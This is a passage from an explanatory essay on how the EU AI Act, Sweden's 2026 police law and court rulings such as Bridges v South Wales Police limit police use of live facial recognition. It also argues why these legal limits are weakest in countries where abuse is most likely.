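Even then, police can use it only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a court or an independent authority. The permission must limit when and where they use the system and whom they look for. In an emergency, police can start without permission and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results.

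These limits on use are substantial, but they do not stop governments from buying the technology. The Act bans only the use of live recognition by the police, whereas for some other practices, such as building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, it bans both selling and using the system. A city can therefore buy cameras and software capable of live recognition and wait for a law that allows the police to switch it on. A European company can also sell the same software to a police force outside the EU without breaching this ban, though export rules might apply.

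The ban also does not cover searches of recorded footage, so a police force that may not scan a protest live could record the crowd and try to identify people later. Other parts of the Act set requirements for "high-risk" systems, which can include biometric identification. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed many of those requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also banned AI systems that produce child abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, but it left the rule on live facial recognition unchanged.

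The exemption for national security may be a bigger gap. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the AI Act does not apply to national security or military uses, although the European Commission wants these exclusions read narrowly. The domestic intelligence services best placed to monitor political groups could therefore be exempt from the rules that bind ordinary police.

### Sweden's decision to allow it

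Sweden has used the EU's exceptions to lift part of the ban. Its parliament voted to let police use live facial recognition from 1 July 2026 (Riksdag, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*). Police may look for victims of kidnapping or trafficking, people about to commit serious violent crimes, and people suspected of or sentenced for serious crimes. They need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, and the same 24-hour rule applies in emergencies.

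According to Biometric Update, Sweden is one of a growing number of European countries that allow police to use live recognition. The EU rule therefore looks more like a default that national parliaments can partly remove than a permanent ban. It still restricts Swedish police, who can't use live recognition to look for shoplifters or to identify everyone at a demonstration.

In 2025 Sweden had also stopped requiring permits for surveillance cameras. Digital Policy Alert's *2025 amendment to the Camera Surveillance Act* describes how operators now make their own assessments and keep records instead of getting permission first. Dropping permits makes it easier to install a system, while the new police law allows a more intrusive use of one. An organisation that assesses its own cameras also has less reason to reject them than an outside authority would.

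It is too early to tell how Swedish police will use their new power. The AI Act requires them to notify the data protection authority of each use, so researchers may eventually be able to compare the number of uses with the number of permits refused. A high approval rate would not by itself prove that the check was weak, since police may apply only in strong cases, just as companies may apply only for export licences they expect to get.

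### When a court intervenes

Courts can stop or change a system that is already running. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had brought the case. The judges found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias.

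The ruling led South Wales Police to improve its policies, but the force later resumed live facial recognition. It could do so because the judges had objected to how it used the technology, and it had addressed their objections. The French Constitutional Council's 2025 ruling on algorithmic video had a similarly limited effect, since Parliament extended its trial of the technology a year later.

These results are disappointing for someone who wants less surveillance, but a law that requires police to justify each watchlist can prevent abuse even if the number of cameras stays the same. Export controls can't do this, because the seller's government has little say over searches that police carry out years after the sale.

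### Why the limits are weakest where abuse is likeliest

For a legal limit to stop an abuse, somebody has to discover it and bring a case, a court has to rule against the government, and the government has to comply. Suppose each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success. The chance that the law stops the abuse is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41 per cent.

If each step has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is less than 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why moderately weak institutions can together provide almost no protection. The steps are also connected, because a ruler who controls the courts can often intimidate journalists and campaigners too.

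Uganda has had a constitutional right to privacy since 1995, but President Museveni's government used Huawei technology to spy on opposition leaders. It also changed the law through acts in 2011 and 2022 that gave it broad powers to punish online speech, with sentences of up to 10 years. Campaigners condemned the acts, but online repression increased.

People can't easily challenge a surveillance system if they don't know that the police have it, and suppliers' contracts sometimes require the buyer to keep the details confidential. A rule requiring governments to publish surveillance contracts and get parliament's approval before buying would help, because it would apply before the police could misuse the system. But a government that intends to spy on its opponents is unlikely to propose such a rule, and may claim a national security exemption from an existing one.

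Legal limits can also disappear while the equipment remains. A democracy with strong courts might install thousands of cameras and control them well for years. A later government that weakens the courts would not need a foreign supplier's permission to use the cameras differently. Limits on purchase would protect against this better than limits on use, but the country would lose whatever help the cameras provide against crime.
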